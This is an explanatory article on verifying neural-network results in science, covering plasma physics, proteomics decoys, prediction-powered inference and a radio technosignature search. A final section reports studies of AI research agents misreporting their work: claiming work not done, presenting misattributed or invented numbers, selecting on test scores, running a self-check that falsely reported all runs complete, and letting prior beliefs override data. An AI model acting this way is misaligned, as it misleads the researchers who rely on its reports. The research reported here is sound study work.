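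In the trained model, when two nearly identical particles were at slightly different heights, the force on the upper one was about twice the force on the lower one at the shortest distance. When the height difference was larger, the force on the lower particle became attractive. The forces were equal at equal heights, but this is weak evidence for the model because the network receives nearly the same inputs for both particles and must give nearly the same answer.

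### Two estimates of each particle's mass

The model explained more than 99% of the variation in acceleration in parts of the recordings held out from training. Yu and colleagues point out that this tests only the sum of the three terms. If a particle's total acceleration is 3, the model could attribute 2 to its neighbours and 1 to its surroundings, or the reverse, and be equally accurate.

They therefore estimated each particle's mass in two ways. The first uses the drag, γ. For these spheres, theory gives γ = 12.2P/d, where P is the gas pressure in pascals and d is the diameter in micrometres. At a pressure of 1 pascal, a drag of 0.95 per second implies a diameter of 12.8 micrometres. Given the density of the plastic, the mass is about 1.66 billionths of a gram.

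The second estimate uses the forces between particles. At equal heights these forces should be equal and opposite, so the two accelerations should differ only by the ratio of the masses. For one pair of unequal particles, the two curves of acceleration against distance coincided when the researchers multiplied one by 2.6, which means that one particle was 2.6 times as heavy. To estimate all the masses together, they fitted the standard formula for electric repulsion in a plasma to every pair:

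force = (A/ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × e^(−ρ/λ),

where ρ is the horizontal distance, A depends on the two charges, and λ is the screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the force.

The two sets of masses agreed closely in all five experiments. This comparison could have refuted the model, because if the networks had counted some of the drag as forces between particles, the masses would probably have disagreed even if the predicted accelerations had stayed accurate. The test is also sensitive, because the mass depends on the cube of the diameter. A drag estimate 10% too low makes the mass 37% too high.

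The agreement is not fully independent, because the researchers set the overall mass scale by fixing the average mass of the largest particles at the manufacturer's value. The forces alone determine only the ratios of the masses, since dividing every mass by 4 and every charge by 2 leaves the predicted accelerations unchanged. The comparison is therefore a strong test of the ratios, but agreement on the overall scale shows only that the drag estimate matches the manufacturer's figure.

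The model then produced results that conflict with standard theory. Charge should increase with the cube root of mass, so a particle eight times as heavy should have twice the charge. In the experiments, charge increased as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on the pressure. At a power of 0.80, the heavier particle would have more than five times the charge. The screening length also varied by almost a factor of three with particle size, although theorists usually assume it depends only on the plasma.

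Yu and colleagues checked whether the method had created these deviations by applying it to a simulation in which the standard rules held. It recovered a power of 0.31, close to the correct 0.33, and nearly the same screening length for every pair, so the deviations are unlikely to be an artifact of the method. But the fitted screening lengths were about 0.5 millimetres instead of the simulation's 0.8, because the formula leaves out the ions that gather beneath each particle. The fitted value therefore describes the combined effect of a particle and its ions, and physicists cannot read it directly as a property of the plasma.

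## Measuring error rates with decoys and trusted measurements

The physicists who studied dusty plasma could test one model closely. Networks in other fields produce thousands or millions of separate predictions, and scientists can check only a few. They can still estimate what share is wrong, either by mixing in candidates they know to be false or by measuring a small sample accurately.

### Counting accepted decoys

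In protein mass spectrometry, researchers cut the proteins in a sample into short chains called peptides. An instrument breaks the peptides into fragments and records the fragments' masses as a spectrum. Software searches a database for the peptide that best matches each spectrum, and a machine learning model, often a neural network, scores the matches. Some matches are wrong because a peptide can fit a spectrum by chance.

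To estimate how many, researchers add decoys to the database. These are shuffled or reversed sequences that should not exist in the sample. A wrong match should be as likely to land on a decoy as on a real sequence, or target, so the number of accepted decoys is an estimate of the number of wrong targets. The false discovery rate is the share of accepted targets that would be wrong on average over many repeats of the experiment. If D decoys and T targets score above a threshold, the estimated rate is

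(D + 1)/T.

With 99 decoys and 10,000 targets, the estimated error rate is (99 + 1)/10,000 = 1%. Researchers usually choose the lowest threshold that keeps the rate at 1% and report every target above it. They expect about 100 of the 10,000 to be wrong but do not know which ones.

He, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy*, proved that the usual formula works for any one threshold fixed in advance but does not strictly control the error rate when researchers choose the threshold after seeing the results. They tend to pick a threshold where decoys happen to be scarce. Adding one to the decoy count corrects for this. The correction matters most for short lists, because even with no accepted decoys, claiming a 1% error rate requires at least 100 accepted targets.

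### When a model learns to recognise decoys

The estimate fails if the model treats decoys differently from wrong targets. Suppose 300 of 10,000 accepted targets are wrong. About 300 decoys should also pass, giving an estimate of 3%. If the model has learned to recognise decoys and rejects two-thirds of those 300, only about 100 pass, and the estimate falls to 1%. According to *Rescoring Peptide Spectrum Matches*, a 2024 review, a model could in the worst case separate targets from decoys perfectly instead of separating right matches from wrong ones.

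This is a danger because many programs train the model on the same decoys that they later count, which is a form of leakage. In *Disc-Hub*, Yu, Wu and Song (2025) compared three ways of training four kinds of model. To measure the true error rate, they added peptides from the plant thale cress to searches of human samples and counted every match to a plant peptide as false. When training and scoring overlapped, the neural networks' measured error rate was higher than the software reported for blood plasma and, under one training scheme, for single cells. When the researchers kept training and scoring separate, the measured rate stayed below the reported one for every model, and the neural networks identified the most peptides.

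Another remedy is to train the model on some of the decoys and hide the labels of the rest until the model has scored everything. *A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios* (2024) describes this method and gives a proof that it controls the false discovery rate.

Some networks infer a peptide's sequence from the spectrum without a database, so there is no database to add decoys to. For these, *De novo peptide sequencing rescoring and FDR estimation with Winnow* (2025) uses a second, small network to convert confidence scores into probabilities of being correct. If the accepted peptides have an average probability of 0.99, about 1% should be wrong. This holds only if the probabilities are accurate for the sample being analyzed, and they may not be, because the second network was trained on other data.

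### Testing the estimate with entrapment

Entrapment tests whether a program's reported error rate is accurate. Researchers add another set of false peptides to the database without labeling them as false, so the program treats them as ordinary targets and cannot learn to reject them as it might reject decoys.

Suppose a program claims a 1% error rate and reports 10,000 peptides, of which 50 are entrapment peptides. At least 0.5% of the list is then false. The true rate is probably higher, because wrong matches also land on the original targets. If the database has r entrapment peptides for each original one, an estimated upper limit is

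(entrapment peptides reported) × (1 + 1/r)/(all peptides reported).

With r = 1, this gives 50 × 2/10,000 = 1%, so the program passes. With 80 entrapment peptides, the limits would be 0.8% and 1.6%, and the test would be inconclusive.

In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) found that only three of 17 published entrapment studies had used a valid method to show that a program controls its errors. A common mistake was to treat a lower limit on the error rate as the error rate itself. Yu and colleagues also used the lower limit. Their plant database was smaller than the human one, so the upper limit would be more than twice the lower one. Their evidence that some training methods fail is therefore stronger than their evidence that the separated method works.

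Wen and colleagues also devised a tighter upper limit, which pairs each original peptide with its own shuffled version. It adds extra errors only when the shuffled version outscores the original, with one added if the original missed the threshold and two if the original passed. If 30 of the 50 entrapment peptides outscore originals that missed the threshold and two outscore originals that passed, the estimate is (50 + 30 + 4)/10,000 = 0.84%.

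They first applied these limits to four established programs for a method that selects and fragments peptides one at a time. All four appeared to control their error rates. They then tested three programs for data-independent acquisition, a newer method that fragments many peptides together, producing overlapping spectra. One of these programs, DIA-NN, uses neural networks to score matches. The table shows how many data sets fell into each category when the programs reported a 1% error rate.

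| Program | Peptides: passed / unclear / failed | Proteins: passed / unclear / failed |
|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 1 / 8 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 7 |
| Spectronaut | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA | 1 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 4 |

Most of the failures were modest, with true error rates of perhaps 1–3%. The largest for proteins was EncyclopeDIA's, at 6.7–9.1% on one human data set. DIA-NN and Spectronaut did worst on peptides from single cells, with estimated rates of 2.3–4.7% and 3.8–7.6%, respectively. On that data set, DIA-NN reported 48% more peptides than it would have with a threshold that kept the estimated rate at 1%. A program that underestimates its errors can therefore look more sensitive than one that estimates them accurately.

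Critics have called it circular to test shuffled decoys with shuffled entrapment peptides, because both may miss the same kinds of error. For example, neither resembles a real peptide that differs from the correct one by a single amino acid. Wen and colleagues accept part of this objection but point out that the lower limit requires only that the entrapment peptides be absent from the sample. The objection therefore makes a passing result less convincing but does not undermine a failing one.

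Entrapment can also detect leakage. The network in *Carafe enables high quality in silico spectral library generation* predicts each peptide's spectrum, and its developers sometimes trained it on the same measurements they later analysed. At a claimed error rate of 1%, the estimated upper limit on DIA-NN's actual error rate was 1.02% with these predictions and 1.00% with DIA-NN's own, so the reuse apparently did no harm.

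The entrapment test can itself fail when a search has two steps, as Yi and Fu (2026) showed in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*. Researchers use two-step searches for very large databases, such as those of gut microbes. The first step keeps only proteins with at least some evidence, and the second searches the shortened list. Entrapment proteins match only by chance, so the first step removes most of them and leaves few to reveal errors in the second. In simulations with known answers, ordinary entrapment made a faulty search look sound. Yi and Fu solved this by keeping or discarding each entrapment sequence together with its real partner. When they treated decoys the same way, the two-step search kept its error rate near 1% on two sets of gut samples and found 26% and 52% more peptides than a single search.

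### Correcting predictions with a few measurements

Decoys work only where scientists can make false candidates that behave like real errors. Often they cannot, but they can measure some cases accurately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a few trusted measurements, or labels, with many predictions. The estimate of an average is

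average prediction on unlabelled data + average of (measurement − prediction) on labelled data.

The second term corrects for the network's typical error. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, under the name "difference estimator".

Suppose a network classifies 100,000 galaxies and labels 30% of them as spirals. Experts classify another 500, chosen at random. Among these, the network wrongly labels 33 galaxies as spirals and misses 13 real spirals, so the average correction is (13 − 33)/500 = −0.04. The corrected fraction is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.

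The 95% interval is ±1.96 × √(s²/n + v/N), where s is the standard deviation of the corrections, n is the number of labelled galaxies, v is the variance of the predictions and N is the number of unlabelled galaxies. Here s is 0.3 and v is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the interval is ±1.96 × √(0.09/500 + 0.21/100,000), or about ±0.026. The expert labels alone would give ±0.038, and astronomers would need about 1,060 of them to reach ±0.026. Treating the predictions as correct would give 0.30 ± 0.003, which looks far more precise but excludes the better estimate of 0.26.

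The method requires no assumption about how accurate the network is. If its predictions are poor, the corrections vary more and the interval widens but still contains the true value about 95% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on fully labeled data. To show that more than 20% of galaxies are spirals, they needed 189 labels with the method and 449 using labels alone. For deforestation in the Amazon, the numbers were 21 and 35.

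They also studied whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in disordered regions, using AlphaFold to predict which regions are disordered. Treating the predictions as fact greatly overstated the link. The combined method needed 316 labels to confirm that a link exists, compared with 799 when using labels alone.

### When the correction is wrong

The labelled sample must represent the cases the network analyses. Suppose the experts label only bright galaxies, on which the network's errors cancel out. The correction is then zero, the estimate stays at 0.30, and the narrow interval excludes the true value. A laboratory that tests only its highest-scoring protein designs has the same problem if it wants to know how many of the others would work.

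Researchers can correct for this if they know how the sample was chosen. If experts label bright galaxies five times as often as faint ones, each labeled faint galaxy can count five times as much. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to samples that differ in recorded features such as brightness. Every kind of case must still have some chance of being labeled.

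Such adjustments don't help when the chance of a label depends on the true value being measured in a way that the recorded features don't capture. Song, Kluger and colleagues showed this in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), using data on house prices and satellite-based predictions for 46,418 places. They made expensive places 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to receive a label, then estimated how price depends on income and other factors. Every method gave biased results, including the one that used only labels.

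The network must also not have trained on the labels used to correct it, because its errors on those cases will be unusually small. Song and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 labels and reused 1,000 of them for the correction. For two of the three factors, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. With separate labels, coverage was close to 90%. Researchers with few labels can divide them into, say, five groups and predict each group with a model trained on the other four.

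Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, guards against this by multiplying the contribution of the predictions by a weight λ:

average label + λ × (average prediction on unlabelled data − average prediction on labelled data).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 uses only the labels. The software chooses λ based on how closely the predictions and labels agree. The proof that the result improves on labels alone applies only as the number of labels becomes large, although the software's developers said that it always improves.

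*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how PPI++ performs with few labels. The same labels are used to compute the estimate and to choose λ, which sets how far to trust the predictions, and errors in λ add noise. For normally distributed data and unlimited predictions, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 500 labels the correlation must exceed 0.045, and the galaxy network's is about 0.78. With 18 labels it must exceed 0.25. The method is therefore least useful to investigators with a handful of labels and a network of unknown quality, even though they would want it most.

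One extension of the method, *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026), uses a network's whole predicted distribution instead of a single value. All these versions correct an average or a similar summary, but they do not identify which galaxies the network has misclassified. Song and colleagues also warn that a narrow interval is not evidence that the model is accurate.

### Looking again

When a network produces a short list of remarkable claims, an average error rate is little help, so scientists need to check each claim. They can check a signal from the sky by pointing the telescope at the same place again.

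*A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars* (Ma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) searched more than 480 hours of recordings from the Green Bank Telescope in the United States for radio signals from technology beyond Earth. The main difficulty is interference from human technology, so the telescope observed each star three times and pointed elsewhere after each observation. A signal from the star should appear only when the telescope points at it, while interference usually also appears when it points elsewhere. The signal should also cover a narrow band of frequencies and drift in frequency as the transmitter and the Earth move relative to each other.

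No confirmed alien signals exist to train on, so the researchers added artificial ones to real recordings. A neural network compressed each short stretch of data into a few numbers, and a set of decision trees used these to classify the stretch as containing a signal or not. The search covered about 115 million overlapping stretches and returned 2.9 million events. The researchers discarded the frequencies with the most interference and kept only events with a confidence above 90%, which left 20,515. They inspected these by eye and selected eight signals from five stars. Two earlier searches of the same stars with conventional software had found nothing similar.

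Five of the eight had a confidence score of 99.9%, but this is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Half of the training examples contained an artificial signal, so even a perfectly accurate score would mean odds of 999 to 1 only if half of the recorded stretches also contained a signal. If only one stretch in a million contains a real signal, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 1,000. Interference can also imitate the expected pattern. If it switched on and off at random between the six observations, it would match the pattern once in 64 times (2⁶), and the recordings contain millions of interfering signals.

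The telescope had recorded the eight signals in 2016. On 21 May 2022, the researchers observed the five stars again with the same set-up. The network returned 72 events, and none resembled the original eight. Ma and colleagues conclude only that the signals are not persistent, and they encourage further observations.

The failed repeat is good evidence against a transmitter that broadcasts continuously at the original strength and frequency, but weak evidence against one that broadcasts occasionally. If a transmitter were on 10% of the time, one repeat would miss it 90% of the time, and astronomers would need 22 separate attempts for a 90% chance of catching it. The failure also does not prove that the signals were interference, since interference comes and goes too. Interference is still much more likely, because it is common and nobody has confirmed an alien transmission.

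The repeat also depended on the same network, because the researchers inspected only the events it flagged. One of the eight signals was weaker than any of the artificial signals used in training, so the network could easily have missed it the second time even if it was still there. Searching the new recordings directly at the eight original frequencies would be a more independent check. If a signal reappeared, a second telescope far from the first could help rule out local interference.

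## AI agents that analyse experimental data

The networks in earlier sections each do one step of an analysis that scientists have designed. An agent built on a language model can carry out the whole analysis. Given a question and some data files, it writes a short program, runs it, reads the output and decides what to try next. After many steps, it chooses which results to report and drafts the conclusions. The data can influence those conclusions only through the output of the programs. But the language model learned much of the published literature in training, and it may base its conclusions on that literature instead.

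Agents can already complete whole studies. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, archived data from particle colliders and a short description of each measurement. The agent selected the collisions, estimated backgrounds and uncertainties, did the statistical analysis and wrote the paper. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had previously made one of these measurements with those data. They warn that agents make mistakes, sometimes subtle ones, and that experts must check everything.

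Four kinds of failure need different checks. An agent can invent data, results or citations. Its code may not do what its text describes. It can run many analyses and report only the most favourable. It can also draw conclusions that go beyond the data.

### Conclusions that do not depend on the data

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents use the data they receive by changing the data and running the agents again. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about real single-cell data, which record the activity of many genes in individual cells. For each question, they made altered versions of the files. One version shuffled the cells and genes without affecting the answer. Another removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. A third reversed the evidence, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell,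 so that a different answer became correct.

Agents running on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data, according to results published in October 2026. When the evidence pointed to a new answer, they gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the old one in 30%. In one run, the agent found that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but still answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left".

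Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent also followed the reversed evidence and reacted when the evidence was missing, either by changing its answer or by reporting the problem. By this standard, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 95% to 41%. Two GPT-5.6 models scored 33% and 35%.

On ten of the questions, the researchers also replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, near chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. They could therefore analyse the data but often let prior knowledge override it, much as a reconstruction network fills gaps in a scan from its prior.

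Keeping a well-established answer when one data set contradicts it can be reasonable, but in most of the runs where agents did this, they never mentioned a conflict. The multiple-choice format also let agents find the original answer by elimination after the evidence was gone. That does not excuse the failures with reversed evidence, where the data supported another listed option. In real research, keeping the established answer in this way would do the most harm when the data contain a discovery that contradicts the literature.

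An agent that analyses the data correctly can still read too much into the results. Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, works on a data set for up to 12 hours, running about 42,000 lines of code and reading about 1,500 papers. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had experts check 102 statements from three of its reports without access to the code or papers behind them. The experts confirmed 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. These percentages imply that 19 statements were interpretations and 11 of them were accurate, so the true accuracy rate for interpretations could plausibly be from about 35% to 80%.

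In one run, Kosmos studied brain chemistry in cooled mice and concluded that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. But the data included only the amount of each molecule, which can rise because cells make more of it or use less. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the data could not rule out new production.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a similar problem in AI research. The agents managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but an expert criticised one of their two studies for generalising from limited experiments.

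### Papers that do not match the work

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists chose each research direction and set conditions for success. All the work was computational, so the results measure how honestly and competently the agents reported their work rather than their skill with laboratory data.

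None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check. The most common problems were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). Only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the code had calculated them.

A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, so failing does not mean that most of its content was false. Some newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none.

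An agent's own checks can mislead it. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to look for missing runs, which took its list of expected runs from the same script. The program therefore reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

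Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, looked at where the unsupported numbers in these papers came from. Annotators compared 211 reported results with the agents' files and found 53 that the files did not support. In 47 cases, the number was in the files but belonged to something else. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another credited a new method with the simpler baseline's score. The other six numbers were not in the files. The researchers conclude that agents misattribute real numbers more often than they report numbers with no source.

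That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one would usually match something, and the annotators could then have classed it as misattributed. When the researchers slightly altered the reported values to create numbers that were certainly wrong, 88% of these also had a match in the files. In one case, a multiplier of 1.57 matched a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

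Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested the integrity check. The original judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best-scoring agent. With a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's agents still had the cleanest papers, but 12 of 30 papers passed instead of six. The ranking of companies therefore seems more reliable than the exact failure rate.

Agents appear to invent things less often than they exaggerate, but invention is not rare. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) counted failures by eight agents on 100 research tasks. It recorded 625 cases of claims that went beyond the evidence, 312 of invented methods or citations and 125 of invented results. Cases of invented results ranged from three for the best agents to 36 for the worst.

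### Choosing the best of many analyses

An agent can mislead readers with a correctly computed result if it tried many analyses and chose the most favourable one. If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 independent analyses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

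Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same real data and question but assigned them opposing beliefs. One question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The instructions asked for rigorous analysis without requesting a particular result, yet the reported results tended to match the assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Some of the gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real link.

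The final reports gave little sign of this. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the 160 reports, and human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40 by majority vote. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so anyone can now search cheaply for the answer they prefer. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a leading model.

Selection can also be part of an agent's design. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, September 2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which score their own candidate studies and build on the best one. The researchers took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training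 and validation results; afterwards, it did so 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were therefore using test scores to choose candidates, which inflates the scores they report.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels, so a valid score could not be much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97–100% in four of 20 runs. In these runs it had used only part of the data or generated its own, and the final papers did not always disclose this. It had not looked at the test answers.

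### Blind analysis, fixed plans and untouched data

Scientists had ways to avoid choosing an analysis for the result it gives long before AI agents existed. In a blind analysis, nobody sees the result until every choice is final. Physicists often develop a method on simulated data and only then look at the real data that could contain the signal. Moreno and colleagues used this approach with their agents. Other agents reviewed the work at each stage, and people controlled the step that revealed the result.

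Another form of blinding adds a secret number to the data. Analysts then cannot steer the answer towards the value they expect, because they do not know what that value has become. This could also expose agents that answer from memory. If the published value is 50 and the secret number is 7, an agent that analyses the data should get about 57, while one that recalls the published value may report 50.

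Blinding an agent requires care because the agent can read anything in the files it receives. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, one agent read a file name stored inside a compressed file and discovered that they had swapped some data.

A pre-specified test follows a plan that sets the measure, the exclusions and the statistical method before anyone analyses the data. If there is no effect, this test has a 5% chance of a false alarm at a 5% threshold, however many other analyses the agent tries afterwards. The plan needs a date that the agent cannot change, and someone has to compare the plan with the final report.

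Testing on data the agent has not used can reveal whether an earlier result came from selection. If an agent tries many useless classifiers on random measurements and keeps the one with the best test score, that classifier may seem to predict a diagnosis, but on new cases it will on average do no better than a coin toss. If the agent sees the new score and tries again, the new cases are no longer an independent test, because the agent is now using them to select a classifier.

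Miao and colleagues propose the m-value to measure how unusual a reported result is among reasonable analyses of the same data. Agents run many such analyses, and the m-value is twice the share whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. If 20 of 1,000 analyses are that extreme, the m-value is 0.04. Of the results human researchers reported on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the researchers had chosen analyses at random. A low m-value is a warning but does not prove an error, because an unusual analysis may be the best one. A typical result can still be wrong if most of the analyses ignore the same confounder.

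### What an execution log can prove

Agents can record every command and its output, which human researchers rarely do. In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), physicists asked their agent to keep an analysis note with links to the code and outputs. Such records make some failures much easier to find. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in a set of studies, half of which were flawed. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

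Even with the logs, it detected 78% of the flawed studies and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only one study in ten were flawed, about 22% of its warnings would be correct (0.1 × 0.78 / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9 × 0.30)), so people would still have to review each one.

A complete log shows which code ran on which files, how many analyses the agent tried, and whether a reported number came from the run that the paper describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that automates this last check by comparing the words around each number in the paper with the labels in the result files. Annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But the program certified only about a quarter of all reported results, and most of the others were also traceable. An agent may have calculated a number without saving it, so a missing record should be investigated rather than treated as evidence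 of fabrication.

A log cannot prove that a conclusion depended on the data. Zhang and Li argue that two agents could take exactly the same steps on the original data, even though only one of them would change its answer if the evidence changed. Their logs would be identical, so only a second run with altered data could distinguish them. A log also cannot show that the data were sound. An analysis of the cancer microbe table could have been carried out correctly and left a log with no errors, although many of the microbes in the table were misidentified human DNA.

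### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of about 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), the agents worked for 21 hours and found a pattern of repeated DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

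A sequence search can show that the pattern exists, how common it is and which genes lie near it. Other researchers can confirm this from the same sequences. The resemblance to CRISPR suggests that the enzyme and the repeats work together, but only laboratory work can show whether they do. Biologists would have to test whether cells make the enzyme and copy the repeats into RNA, what the enzyme acts on, and whether altering the repeats stops it from working. Turning the system into a useful tool would take further experiments.

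In Burger's terms, the pattern is a hypothesis, not evidence of a new biological mechanism. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. MIT Technology Review reported that critics also pointed to earlier research and suggested that Anthropic had exaggerated the finding.

### When testing becomes the bottleneck

If agents propose ideas faster than laboratories can test them, the backlog of untested ideas grows. A laboratory that has five ideas a month and tests four adds 12 to its backlog in a year. If AI raises the number of ideas to 20 a month and the laboratory still tests four, it adds 192 a year.

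Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that checking hypotheses has already become a bottleneck, because AI produces them quickly while experts still evaluate them slowly and by hand. This is their assessment of the field rather than a measurement of the backlog.

Some researchers want to automate more of the checking, for example with software that tests whether a proposed formula follows from accepted theory. They acknowledge that this cannot work as broadly as it does in mathematics, because the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms. A formula can also follow correctly from a theory and still fail in an experiment where the theory's assumptions do not hold.

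*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) points out that software can check a mathematical proof in seconds, while a quantum-chemical calculation of a material's stability takes hours and gives only an indirect answer. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.

Some researchers propose training agents with scientific simulations, which would give faster feedback but also pass on any errors in the simulator. They also want a central registry in which developers record AI-generated hypotheses before testing them. This would help counter selection across many studies, because readers could see how many hypotheses had failed as well as which had succeeded.

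Agents that control laboratory robots could shorten the queue for experiments and record failed ones, which journals rarely publish. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues in which a model trained on unpublished failures chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. But the results of automated experiments can still be misinterpreted. The A-Lab's software, for example, misidentified known disordered compounds as new ordered ones.

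Repeating an experiment automatically also does not reveal an error that affects every run, such as a contaminated reagent or a miscalibrated instrument. Blank samples can expose contamination, and samples of known composition can expose a faulty calibration, but someone has to include them. If a result is unexpected, repeating the experiment in a second laboratory with its own materials and instruments is a stronger check than more runs in the first.
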